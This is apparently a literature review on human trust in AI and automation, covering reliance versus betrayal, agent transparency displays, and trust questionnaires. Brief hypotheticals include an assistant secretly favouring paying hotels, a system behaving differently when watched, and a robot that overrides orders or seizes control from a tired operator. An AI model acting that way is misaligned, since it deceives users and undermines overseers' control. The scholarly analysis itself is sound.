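Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, propose a model of trust in AI that returns to the 1995 view of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but keeps performance, process and purpose as the user's grounds for it. Purpose is still defined as the perception that people are using the system as its designer intended, a condition that a slot machine would also meet.

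Some differences between trusting people and trusting machines do not depend on the trustee's qualities. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Participants who thought they had a human partner delegated more if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. That belief made no difference to participants who knew they had a machine, and their decisions followed their trust more closely.

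Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible for what a machine does. The experiment also supports the volition condition's emphasis on perception, because both groups dealt with the same controller and their beliefs about it changed how they decided to delegate.

### Reliance and betrayal

Many philosophers think that engineering psychologists are studying something other than trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that we cannot guard everything we care about, so we must leave some of it in other people's care. Trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk, would have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied only on his habits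 and he had promised them nothing.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes how later philosophers developed the distinction between relying on someone and trusting them. We rely on someone when we predict their behaviour from their record, without considering their motives. We trust them when we expect something of them because they have goodwill towards us or have made a commitment. If AI systems have neither motives nor commitments, we can rely on them, but it is a category error to speak of trusting them.

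Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, holds a strong form of this view. *Keep Trusting*, an article on the objection, quotes him as calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise argue that talk of trust is misplaced for voice assistants, however much people rely on them.

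An example from Manzini and colleagues is a good test of these views. A user treats an AI assistant like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. Suppose the flights leave on time and the rooms are clean, but the user pays several hundred dollars a year more than necessary.

On the reliance view, the user made a bad prediction about a product, and the assistant did not betray them. This seems right about the assistant, and it directs any resentment at the company, which, unlike the assistant, can answer for what it did. But the user's prediction was reasonable. Every booking had worked, and studying the successful trips more closely would not have exposed the problem. The user needed to ask whose interests the assistant served, which on this view is a question about trust rather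 than reliance.

*Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that some forms of trust require a trustee with motives or moral standing, but argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards objects. Someone who trusts in this sense has stopped asking whether the person or thing is doing its job. This describes the holidaymaker well, since the overcharging lasted only because the user had stopped comparing prices. However, the same attitude would have let a bug that sorted the hotels wrongly go unnoticed, and most people would think that secretly selling the user's bookings was worse than a bug. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would probably not call the attitude trust. It is closer to what Luhmann called confidence, in which people no longer consider the alternatives.

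The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to explain what makes AI trustworthy without mentioning motives. As Mitja Kara summarises their view, an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. If the holiday assistant's intended function includes steering customers to paying hotels, it fulfils that function reliably. It could then be judged untrustworthy only for breaching the ethical limits, and people in the travel business may not agree on where those limits lie.

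Others argue that trust in a machine is really trust in the people behind it, such as its designers or the experts who checked it. This view explains the holiday case most naturally. The company betrayed the user because it knew what the user expected and chose to profit from that. The view also fits the 2007 revision of the Mayer model, which allowed organisations to be trustees.

Machines can also fail their users without anyone betraying them. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice because its developers trained it on a forum where laypeople discuss their health. The developers may have meant well but been careless. The 1995 definition also required an identifiable party to trust, and users may not know who that is, because one company often makes the AI model while another builds the product.

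For the same reason, we should not assume that an AI system always serves its maker. The forum post *reasons not to trust ai* recommends expecting an AI's behaviour to follow its developers' interests. This expectation is reasonable for the holiday assistant, but the medical assistant's bad advice serves nobody, including its developers.

Manzini and colleagues offer another argument for applying the concept of trust to AI directly. They argue that reliance requires regular, predictable behaviour, whereas AI systems are complex, opaque and able to act in ways their developers did not intend. Using these systems therefore involves uncertainty, which they see as part of trust. Uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it cannot distinguish a trustee from the weather, because rain is also uncertain and a farmer does not trust it.

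The dispute matters less in practice than its tone suggests. Someone who thinks we only rely on machines and someone who thinks we trust the machines' makers would both tell the holidaymaker to find out how the company earns its money. They would disagree mainly about what to call the user's attitude to the assistant itself.

### Competence and alignment

Work on AI assistants since 2024 has mostly kept the word "trust" but changed the grounds for trusting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Manzini and colleagues define alignment more cautiously as a match with the user's values and interests. An assistant can match someone's interests without having motives, so this definition avoids much of the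 philosophical dispute.

Manzini and colleagues consider an assistant trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its user. Its developers therefore need the competence to make it capable, and the competence, motives and commitments to align it. The holiday assistant is capable but misaligned because its developer lacked the motive to align it. The developers of the medical assistant may have had the motive but lacked the competence. Users can rarely check any of this themselves, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside regulators.

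In a footnote, they explain that alignment covers both integrity and benevolence. Merging the two is convenient but hides cases in which they conflict. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to write a glowing reference for a former employee without mentioning that the employee was dismissed for theft. Writing it would serve the manager's immediate interests, but refusing would follow a principle of honesty that the manager normally accepts. An assistant that refused would show integrity but, at least in the manager's view, little benevolence. A single rating of alignment would not show which of the two the manager had in mind.

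Other writers extend integrity and benevolence from the user to society. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature review, includes a definition in which integrity means conforming to ethical and social norms, and benevolence means acting in society's best interest. In the 1995 model, integrity meant following principles the trustor found acceptable, and benevolence meant goodwill towards that trustor. Refusing to write the reference is benevolent under the newer definition, because it protects the next employer, and arguably the opposite under the older one. A study that reports how benevolent an AI system seems to people therefore has to specify towards whom.

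The newer work also tends to treat trustworthiness as a fact about the system. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use the word both for an objective property of the trustee and for the trustor's perception of it. Ability, benevolence and integrity were perceptions in the 1995 model. Manzini and colleagues ask when trust is justified, so they look at what the assistant and its developers are actually like. Perceived and actual trustworthiness can easily differ. A company could give the holiday assistant a warmer voice, and users might well think it more benevolent even though it still booked the same hotels.

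### Whether people judge AI on more than ability

Recent evidence suggests that people distinguish between the three factors when they judge an AI assistant, and rate its ability highest. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post, and for some participants it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Participants then rated statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" from 1 to 7.

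Mao and colleagues also asked how intelligent and how human-like the assistant seemed, and estimated how strongly each impression went with each factor when they held the other constant. In these estimates, 0 means no association:

| | Average rating | Association with perceived intelligence | Association with human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
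| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Participants' ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity were related but clearly separable, so they did not just reflect one overall opinion. Human-likeness was associated only with benevolence, and its small associations with ability and integrity could easily be due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect from Lee and See's remark about machines with human characteristics. It may also help explain older results, such as an experiment by Waytz and colleagues, cited in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. Such features may increase trust by making a machine seem well-meaning, but the Reddit study measured human-likeness and benevolence in the same survey, so it cannot show that one caused the other.

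The high ratings for ability do not prove that ability is the main basis of people's trust, as it was for Muir and Moray's operators. A person can rate a surgeon's skill at 7 and honesty at 4, and refuse the operation because of the honesty rating. To find out how much each factor counts, Mao and colleagues would also have had to measure the participants' willingness to be vulnerable, for instance by asking whether they would act on the assistant's fact-check.

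The benevolence rating is also hard to interpret. An average of 4.14 is almost exactly the midpoint, which could mean that participants saw moderate goodwill or that they did not know how to answer. They saw the assistant once, with text the researchers had prepared. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, and people who have used an assistant every day for a year might give firmer answers.

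Other research suggests that people respond to an AI system's apparent values as well as its skill. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites earlier work in which users put more trust in AI agents whose values seemed close to their own. Its own experiment prompted an AI to take on personality traits and opinions, and found that sharing a user's opinions had much stronger effects than sharing their personality. Mayer and colleagues wrote in 1995 that employees see more benevolence in a new supervisor whose attitudes resemble their own. Similarity is a poor guide to benevolence in either case. The holiday assistant could share all of its user's opinions and still book a hotel because the hotel paid for the booking. Similarity is perhaps a worse guide with AI than with people, because a developer can adjust an assistant's opinions to suit each customer.

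## Why agent transparency might raise trust, or replace it

If a machine's pleasant manner is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust, its users need better evidence. Designers of agent displays try to provide it by showing what the agent plans to do, why, and what outcome it predicts. This information may give people grounds to trust the agent, but it may also let them check its work so closely that they no longer need to trust it.

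### The SAT model, level by level

Chen and colleagues sort the information an agent's display should contain into three levels. Suppose an operator must get images of a bridge before an army convoy has to cross it at noon. There is fog in the valley. The operator has two unmanned aircraft, and a planning agent recommends sending the farther one.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. On the operator's map, a dashed line runs from the farther aircraft to the bridge and becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. A line of text gives the goal, and each aircraft's icon shows its fuel and current task. The display doesn't show why the agent passed over the nearer aircraft.

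Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell that Chen and colleagues describe, a vehicle's icon is larger if it can arrive sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task. The nearer aircraft has a large icon, which is faint because the aircraft has only an ordinary camera. The farther one has a small icon, which is solid because the aircraft carries radar that works in fog. A row of blocks shows how much fuel the flight would use, and shading on the map marks a no-fly zone that the route avoids.

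Level 3 adds predictions, their uncertainty and the agent's known limitations. The screen gives an arrival time of 11.40 and a 65 to 90 per cent chance of usable images. A yellow mark beside the weather report shows that it is two hours old, and a note gives the planner's record in fog, which is worse than in clear weather. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges instead of exact probabilities, because people misread exact figures. For example, an improvement from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

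The three levels follow Endsley's three steps of situation awareness. The model also draws on Lee and See's three bases of trust in automation, and on the belief-desire-intention account of agents, which Rao and Georgeff described in 1995. That account describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it aims for and which plans it has committed to. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) places desires and intentions at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2. In the bridge mission, the desire is to have images by noon, the intention is to fly the farther aircraft along the dashed line, and one belief is that the valley is foggy. If the fog has lifted, an operator with only Level 1 information cannot see that the plan is based on a false belief.

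The SAT model uses Lee and See's idea of purpose rather narrowly. Lee and See meant the designers' reason for building the system, but at Level 1 of the model, purpose mostly means the agent's current goal. A SAT display can therefore show the operator a lot about what the agent is doing but little about whose interests the agent serves.

Unlike Endsley's steps, the SAT levels need not build on one another. With five minutes left, the operator might need the proposed route and the odds of success but not the reasons. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, although an agent that works out the odds itself saves the operator some effort.

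### Two-way communication

In the 2014 model, information flows only from the agent to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extended the model in 2018 so that the operator can also give the agent information about goals, reasons and predictions. In the bridge mission, the operator may have read that the no-fly zone was lifted an hour ago. Level 2 information shows that the planner is still avoiding the zone, so the operator can tell it to ignore that constraint and find a shorter route.

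The 2018 review calls this the human's "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions. Other things around the agent also affect its plans, but only the human can step in at any point to change the goal, question the reasoning or correct a prediction. The extension also covers teamwork. Both sides should know which tasks belong to the operator, which to the agent and which need both.

A further change was to describe how the three levels affect one another over time. In the review's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree first determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle predicts. On the way, it meets an obstruction, which it remembers and avoids when it sets off for the sign. It then gets stuck in a mud puddle, and because this doesn't match its prediction, it adopts a new goal, getting out. An operator who saw only the original plan would soon have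 badly outdated information.

The review suggests that two-way communication might also make people less likely to accept bad advice. It cites a 1997 flight-planning experiment in which 36 per cent of participants who saw a system's poor recommendation before exploring for themselves went on to choose it. This shows that a remedy would be useful, but not that two-way communication is one. The three research programmes in the review had mostly tested displays that informed the human, leaving communication from the human to the system for future studies.

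### Lyons's account

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons (2013) argued in *Being Transparent about Transparency* that information should concern both the robot and the human. Lyons separates what the robot should convey about itself from what it should show that it knows about the human. "Robot" here can mean any system that acts autonomously in an uncertain and changing environment.

The information about the robot comes in four parts, which Lyons calls models:

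- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and how it is meant to treat humans, including whether it might ever override an order.
- The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. If a rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time, the operator needs to know whether it is checking a victim for signs of life or has stopped working.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. An operator who knows that the robot relies partly on ground sensors can take over more of the navigation when someone has tampered with them.
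- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. For example, the robot may climb to avoid hostile forces and report that its sensors work less well at that height.

The information about the human comes in two parts. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might offer to take on more work, and one that detects dangerous fatigue might take control.

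Lyons's task, analytical and environment models overlap heavily with the SAT levels. The intentional model adds more because it covers the system's wider purpose, which SAT displays tend to leave out. Lyons proposed conveying these models through training as well as the interface, and thought training could be crucial for understanding the intentional and analytical models. An operator could learn in a classroom why the planner exists and how it weighs risks, and then need only the current details during a mission. Lyons therefore advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot for a short time.

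### Three routes from information to reliance

Both accounts list what to show people, but neither explains in detail how the information changes what people do. The 1995 model of trust offers three possibilities. Suppose the operator's trust in the planner is 5 out of 10 and the perceived risk of the bridge flight is 6. Because the risk exceeds the trust, the operator rejects the plan and directs the aircraft by hand.

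Information could change this decision by raising the operator's estimate of the planner's ability. If the display shows that the planner has chosen well on similar missions, the operator's trust might rise to 7, and the operator would accept the plan.

Transparency could also raise perceived integrity or benevolence. Mayer and colleagues count a match between words and actions as a sign of integrity, and a planner shows this when it displays its route and then follows it. An operator might also take a frank display of weaknesses as a sign that the planner or its makers are honest. Trust again rises to 7, even if the operator has learned nothing about how good the plans are.

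Information could instead lower perceived risk and leave trust unchanged. If a live map lets the operator follow the aircraft and call it back, a bad plan will do less harm, so perceived risk might fall to 4. The operator then accepts the plan with trust still at 5. Mayer and colleagues treated control systems this way when they revisited their model in 2007.

An observer would see the same acceptance in all three cases. The routes lead to different results when the planner is in fact poor and the display is accurate:

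| What the information changes | Trust in the poor planner | Reliance on the poor planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | Falls | Falls |
| Perceived integrity or benevolence | Rises, or falls less than it should | Rises, or falls less than it should |
| Perceived risk | Stays the same | Rises if the situation looks safer, falls if it looks more dangerous |

Only the ability route reliably calibrates trust, and Chen and colleagues had this route in mind when they expected transparency to lower trust in unreliable systems. But an operator who learns that the planner is often wrong in fog might trust it as much as before because they value the candour. The 1995 model can't predict the net effect because it doesn't specify how the factors combine.

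Explanations of errors raise a similar problem. Lyons cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people used an imperfect program to find targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust dropped after errors but recovered faster when they had been given reasons for the failures. This is good if the program deserves the trust, but a plausible reason for every failure could also keep people trusting a program they should stop using.

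On the risk route, the outcome depends on how the operator uses the map. An operator who follows the aircraft closely will catch many of a poor planner's mistakes. One who feels safer because the map is there, and then looks at something else, has accepted a bad plan without the protection that made it seem acceptable. Wording could also change perceived risk without adding information. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to gamble when they think in terms of losses. A 75 per cent chance of success is the same as a 25 per cent chance of failure, so any difference in how often operators accept the plan would come from the wording.

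A Level 3 prediction can combine two of the routes in one number. The chance of usable images depends on the fog, which affects perceived risk, and on the planner's skill, which affects perceived ability. An operator who sees the figure fall to 50 per cent can't tell whether the weather has worsened or the planner is bad at this kind of mission. The operator's trust should drop only in the second case.

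The 2018 review reports that showing an agent's uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable agent, apparently because people come to trust it to know its limits. This case is harder to classify. It could be the ability route, since knowing one's limits is a skill, but admitting them also looks honest. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some operators warnings that appear at random. If people value the skill, these warnings should stop raising trust once operators notice that they don't match the agent's errors, but if people value the candour, the effect might last much longer.

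In 2017, Bhaskara reviewed five experiments on agent transparency and concluded that researchers still needed to examine the mechanisms behind its effects. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers have to measure perceived ability, integrity, benevolence and risk separately from trust, and include an agent that people should reject.

### Does checking replace trust?

The risk route seems to replace trust rather than build it. The 1995 definition of trust holds whether or not one can monitor the other party, and Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a lack of risk taking. If the operator uses Level 2 information to check the planner's reasons for every route, and confirms only the routes that pass, the operator may make excellent decisions but has taken hardly any risk on the planner. A researcher who counted accepted plans as trusting behaviour might record an increase where Mayer and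 colleagues would record a decrease.

Monitoring can also damage relationships between people. Mayer and colleagues cite Strickland's suggestion that supervisors watch employees more closely when they trust them less. They also cite Kruglanski's suggestion that employees may take this monitoring as a sign of distrust and cheat when they get the chance. Supervisors who expect employees to cheat then keep monitoring them.

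In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." She was discussing British public life, where institutions published more about themselves while people reported trusting them less. She argues that transparency removes secrecy but may not reduce deception, and deception is what harms trust. Transparency can even encourage deception, since head teachers who know that others will read their references may write bland ones. Families and friends often trust each other deeply without disclosing everything.

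In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen builds on this argument and thinks O'Neill understated the harm. If experts have to justify themselves to people outside their field, they may stop doing things they can't easily explain. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely on how little they spent on administration. This pushed charities to cut so many staff that they became less effective, though the measure seemed sensible to donors. Nguyen still thinks transparency is often necessary, because experts can be corrupt or biased, but regards it as a form of surveillance that also does harm.

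Something similar could happen with the planner. Suppose it finds a route that is safer for forty small reasons, and the screen has room for three. If the designers allow only recommendations whose reasons the operator can understand, the planner has to suggest a worse route. If they allow the better route but show only three reasons, the explanation leaves out most of what decided the choice and misinforms the operator, even though the planner has no motive to deceive anyone.

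The rest of the argument applies less well to automated systems. Metzen (2025) points out in *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* that philosophers often argue for or against transparency in general when their arguments concern only one form of it. O'Neill and Nguyen mainly discuss people who must account for themselves to a wide public. An automated planner does not resent an operator who reads its reasons, and an ordinary one does not plan differently because its reasons are displayed. Kruglanski's cycle therefore can't start with the machine, but it might start with the operator if the system follows Lyons's human state model and monitors the operator for signs of fatigue. An operator who suspected that the commander also received the readings could well feel distrusted.

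### Openness and early checking

The earlier literature that Mayer and colleagues were trying to unify contains a good reply to the objection. Five of the accounts they list, including those of John Butler and Aneil Mishra, treat openness as a ground of trust. Mayer and colleagues argued that openness towards people in general would affect perceived integrity, and that openness towards the trustor would affect perceived benevolence. So in their model, a trustee can earn trust by sharing information.

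Much of the apparent conflict with O'Neill and Nguyen disappears if we ask who chose to disclose the information. A manager who volunteers bad news could have kept quiet, so the disclosure is evidence of good character. If a regulator required it, the disclosure is evidence only that the rule works. The planner did not choose to be open, but its makers may have chosen to display its failures. An operator who knows that they did has some reason to think better of them, but would have much less reason if the army's contract had required it.

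The other reply is that people who check a trustee early on may have good reason to trust it later. O'Neill accepts this and writes that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". We question people, see how they perform, and adjust our trust accordingly, much as in the feedback loop of the 1995 model. An operator might study every plan in the first week, find that the planner does well in clear weather but poorly in fog, and afterwards study only the plans for foggy missions.

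Checking a machine may even be better preparation for trust than checking a person. Mayer and colleagues worry that strong controls can stop trust from growing, which applies to an employee who may be working carefully only because the supervisor is watching. If the planner produces the same routes whether or not anyone reads its reasons, what the operator learns by watching it remains true afterwards. The worry would still apply to a system that behaved differently under observation.

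A short period of checking can still mislead operators. If the planner is wrong on one mission in ten, about 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of 10) of operators who checked ten plans would find no errors, and might stop checking even though the planner fails quite often. A Level 3 display that included the planner's record over hundreds of missions would give them a far better basis for their trust.

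That record is useful only if it is accurate. The operator sees the planner's reasons and past results on a screen that the planner's maker may also have built, and the data come from sensors the operator can't inspect. O'Neill makes this point about auditors and examiners, who are supposed to make trust unnecessary but have to be trusted themselves. Transparency may therefore move the operator's trust from the planner to the display, where an error could be harder to notice.

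Researchers could test whether transparency had replaced trust or given operators grounds for it by removing the Level 2 and Level 3 information after a period of use. If the information had replaced trust, operators should start rejecting plans again or look for other ways to check them. If it had given them grounds for trust, operators with a good planner should keep accepting its plans, while those with a poor one should remain wary. Operators who had become complacent would accept the plans whether the planner was good or poor.

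## How trust is measured

Researchers have to measure trust to find out whether a display has given operators grounds for it or replaced it. After the bridge mission, a researcher could ask how confident the operator feels about the planner, which is an attitude, or how competent and honest the planner seems, which is a judgement of trustworthiness. The researcher could also count how many plans the operator accepts, which is behaviour. These three measures can easily give different results.

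Bhaskara found that trust ratings in the early transparency experiments were inconsistent, and differences in measurement may be part of the reason. The review *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* checked earlier studies for three elements of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. Researchers had not fully built these into their experiments and questions, so some studies may have measured something other than trust. For example, a participant who loses nothing by following bad advice is not vulnerable to the adviser, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

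### Jian, Bisantz and Drury's checklist

The most popular questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published in a 1998 US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and then in a journal in 2000. Earlier questionnaires were based on their makers' theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They had 120 people rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs. They then grouped the words that people found similar and wrote a statement for each group.

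Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Some statements describe feelings, such as being confident in the system or wary of it, and others are judgements, such as that the system is dependable or deceptive. The total score therefore mixes attitude with perceived trustworthiness. None of the statements describes a willingness to depend on the system when something important is at stake.

The method had some odd results, such as using the statement that the system is reliable to represent a group of words that included "friendship" and "love". The checklist's entry (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, criticises the lack of any explanation of how the words became statements. It is also unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication.

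The item on which respondents rate their familiarity with the system causes a particular problem for research on transparency. A more informative display could well make people feel more familiar with a planner without making them trust it more. If an operator's answer to this item rose from 2 to 6 and the other answers stayed the same, the average would rise by a third of a point, and a researcher would record an increase in trust.

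Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because people's ratings of the words for each correlated at about −0.95. That correlation shows that the words have opposite meanings, but a person can still have both feelings about one machine. An operator might generally trust a planner but be wary of it in fog. Some researchers therefore report separate scores for trust and distrust, though Scharowski and colleagues (2025) consider distrust comparatively overlooked in research on people and AI.

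Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original checklist is skewed towards positive ratings. This is a serious problem when assessing whether operators trust a system too much. It matters less when comparing two displays, as long as the skew is the same for both.

Some US Army simulator experiments use a modified checklist with separate questions about four functions: gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and acting. An operator may trust the planner to report how much fuel an aircraft has but not to choose which aircraft to send, and the original checklist would combine the two into one score. The modified version measures trust more specifically but still has no question about vulnerability.

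### Mayer and Davis's scales

Only one of the questionnaires described here directly covers willingness to be vulnerable. Mayer and Davis (1999) used it in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* to survey workers at a small plastics manufacturer about its top managers. It has separate scales for trust, its three factors and propensity to trust. For the three factors, they asked workers questions such as whether the managers were well qualified (ability), would go out of their way to help the worker (benevolence) and kept their word (integrity).

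Four items measured workers' trust in top management. Workers rated whether they would let top management have complete control over their future in the company, and whether they would be comfortable giving it a critical task that they could not monitor. They also rated whether they wanted to keep top management from influencing anything important to them, and whether they wished for a good way to keep an eye on it. Agreement with these last two items indicated less trust.

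This four-item scale had low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.6, when many researchers want at least 0.7. Mayer and Davis attributed this mainly to the small number of items. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between surveys five months apart.

Mayer and Davis also found some evidence that the trust items measure something different from the three factors. During the study, the company replaced an unpopular system for appraising workers' performance. Trust rose from 2.87 to 3.24 on a five-point scale among workers appraised under the new system, and hardly changed among the others. None of the three factors rose significantly more in the first group, but benevolence and integrity came close and the comparison included only 79 workers, which weakens this evidence. A statistical model that treated trust and the three factors as four separate things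 also fitted the answers better than a model with one general opinion, which supports the distinction.

Adapting these items to machines takes some care. If a researcher asks operators whether they wish they had a good way to keep an eye on the planner, those with a transparent display may answer no because they already have one. That answer counts as trust even if they check every route. The item about a critical task that the operator cannot monitor avoids this problem.

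### Malle and Ullman's multidimensional measure

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire for measuring trust in people, robots or AI. Respondents rate how well single words or short phrases describe the agent. The current version has 20 items, listed in full in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024). Performance trust comprises the reliable group (e.g. "predictable") and the competent group (e.g. "skilled"). Moral trust comprises the ethical ("principled"), transparent ("candid") and benevolent ("kind") groups. The original version, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), had 16 items and no benevolent group.

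Malle and Ullman rightly call this a measure of perceived trustworthiness, since an operator could describe the planner as skilled and principled but still be unwilling to risk a mission on it.

The five groups come from a study in which 92 people sorted 41 words into between two and six piles. About three quarters made at least four piles, and the names they gave the piles matched the five groups well. But when people rate an actual agent, their scores for different groups tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. People may know the difference between honesty and kindness but still judge a robot by a more general impression. However, an experiment in Ullman's dissertation found that information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence ratings more than its other ratings.

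Respondents can also mark a word as not fitting the agent, and they do this more often for simple robots, especially with moral words. This is better than forcing them to rate a route planner's benevolence, but it means that an average may come from a minority of respondents. If 30 out of 100 operators rate the planner's benevolence, the average describes only the 30 who thought the word applied.

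The measure poses another problem for studies of transparency, because "transparent" is one of its 20 words. If operators with a more transparent display rate the planner as more transparent, their moral trust score goes up. The researcher can tell from that increase that the operators noticed the display, but not whether they trust the planner.

### Measuring what people do

People may also answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, a weakness that Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*. For example, an operator who has just approved nine plans may not want to admit that they barely read them. Researchers therefore also record behaviour, such as which tasks people give to an agent and when they take back manual control.

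The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of recommendations that someone accepts. It exaggerates the agent's influence when the person would have made the same choice anyway. To avoid this, experimenters can have people choose first, then show them the recommendation and let them switch. Suppose an operator's own choice matches the planner's on 12 of 20 missions, and the operator switches to the planner's choice on 2 of the other 8. The operator ends up agreeing with the planner on 70 per cent of missions, but switches on only 25 per cent of those where their choices first differed.

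Researchers can also time how long people spend checking a recommendation. Less checking may mean more trust, but it may also mean that the display is easier to read or that the operator is busy with something else.

The word "reliance" can refer to different measurements, even within one paper. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) includes a table of recommended measures that defines reliance as making no attempt to override automation, even when it makes mistakes. In their own experiment, the researchers measured reliance as the share of time the automation was switched on.

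### Two operators with the same agreement rate

How often an operator agrees with an agent cannot show whether the operator's trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the agent can do. For example, two operators, Ana and Ben, might each accept 70 of 100 plans from a planner that is right 70 times. Ana reads the intelligence reports and accepts 66 right plans and 4 wrong ones. Ben rejects three plans in ten without reading the reports, to avoid looking lazy, and accepts 49 right plans and 21 wrong ones.

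| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Proper use (right plans accepted) | 66 of 70 (94 per cent) | 49 of 70 (70 per cent) |
| Correct rejection (wrong plans rejected) | 26 of 30 (87 per cent) | 9 of 30 (30 per cent) |
| Correct decisions in total | 92 | 58 |

Both operators accept 70 per cent of the plans from a planner that is right 70 per cent of the time, but Ben is as likely to accept a wrong plan as a right one. He would have made 70 correct decisions, instead of 58, by accepting every plan. A researcher who compared only the acceptance rate with the planner's accuracy would still conclude that both operators were perfectly calibrated.

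Proper use and correct rejection don't show whether Ana trusts the planner or works out every route herself. A researcher could find out by asking her before each decision how likely the planner is to be right. If she says 90 per cent in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog, and the planner is right about that often in each, her trust is well calibrated. A single questionnaire at the end of the session could miss this, since Ana and Ben might both rate the planner 5 out of 7.

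### Do the questionnaires predict behaviour?

Jian and colleagues acknowledged that their checklist still needed testing against how people behave. They suggested making a system worse, then checking whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower ratings.

Ranes and colleagues ran a similar test at a US Army laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators worked on four simulated flying tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to the automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. They completed the checklist after each trial.

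The aviators' scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they handed over a task on their own initiative, or whether they did so when the system prompted them. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it either. Their use depended on the situation instead. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than other tasks, and were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high.

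With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use. The aviators also gave one set of ratings for automation that did four jobs, so someone who trusted it with tracking but not with communications had to give something like an average. Still, the result is consistent with the low correlations between trust and compliance in *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

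Hartzler and colleagues had more success with a new measure for reporting trust in real time. When people reported high trust, they also showed trust in their behavior more often. Asking during the task may work better than asking afterwards, when people have to sum up several minutes of mixed experience.

A trust questionnaire may still be valid if its scores are only weakly linked to behaviour, because perceived risk also affects what people do. A fairer test would compare people who face the same stakes and workload. If the scores still didn't predict anything, it would be hard to justify using them.

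### Do they register change?

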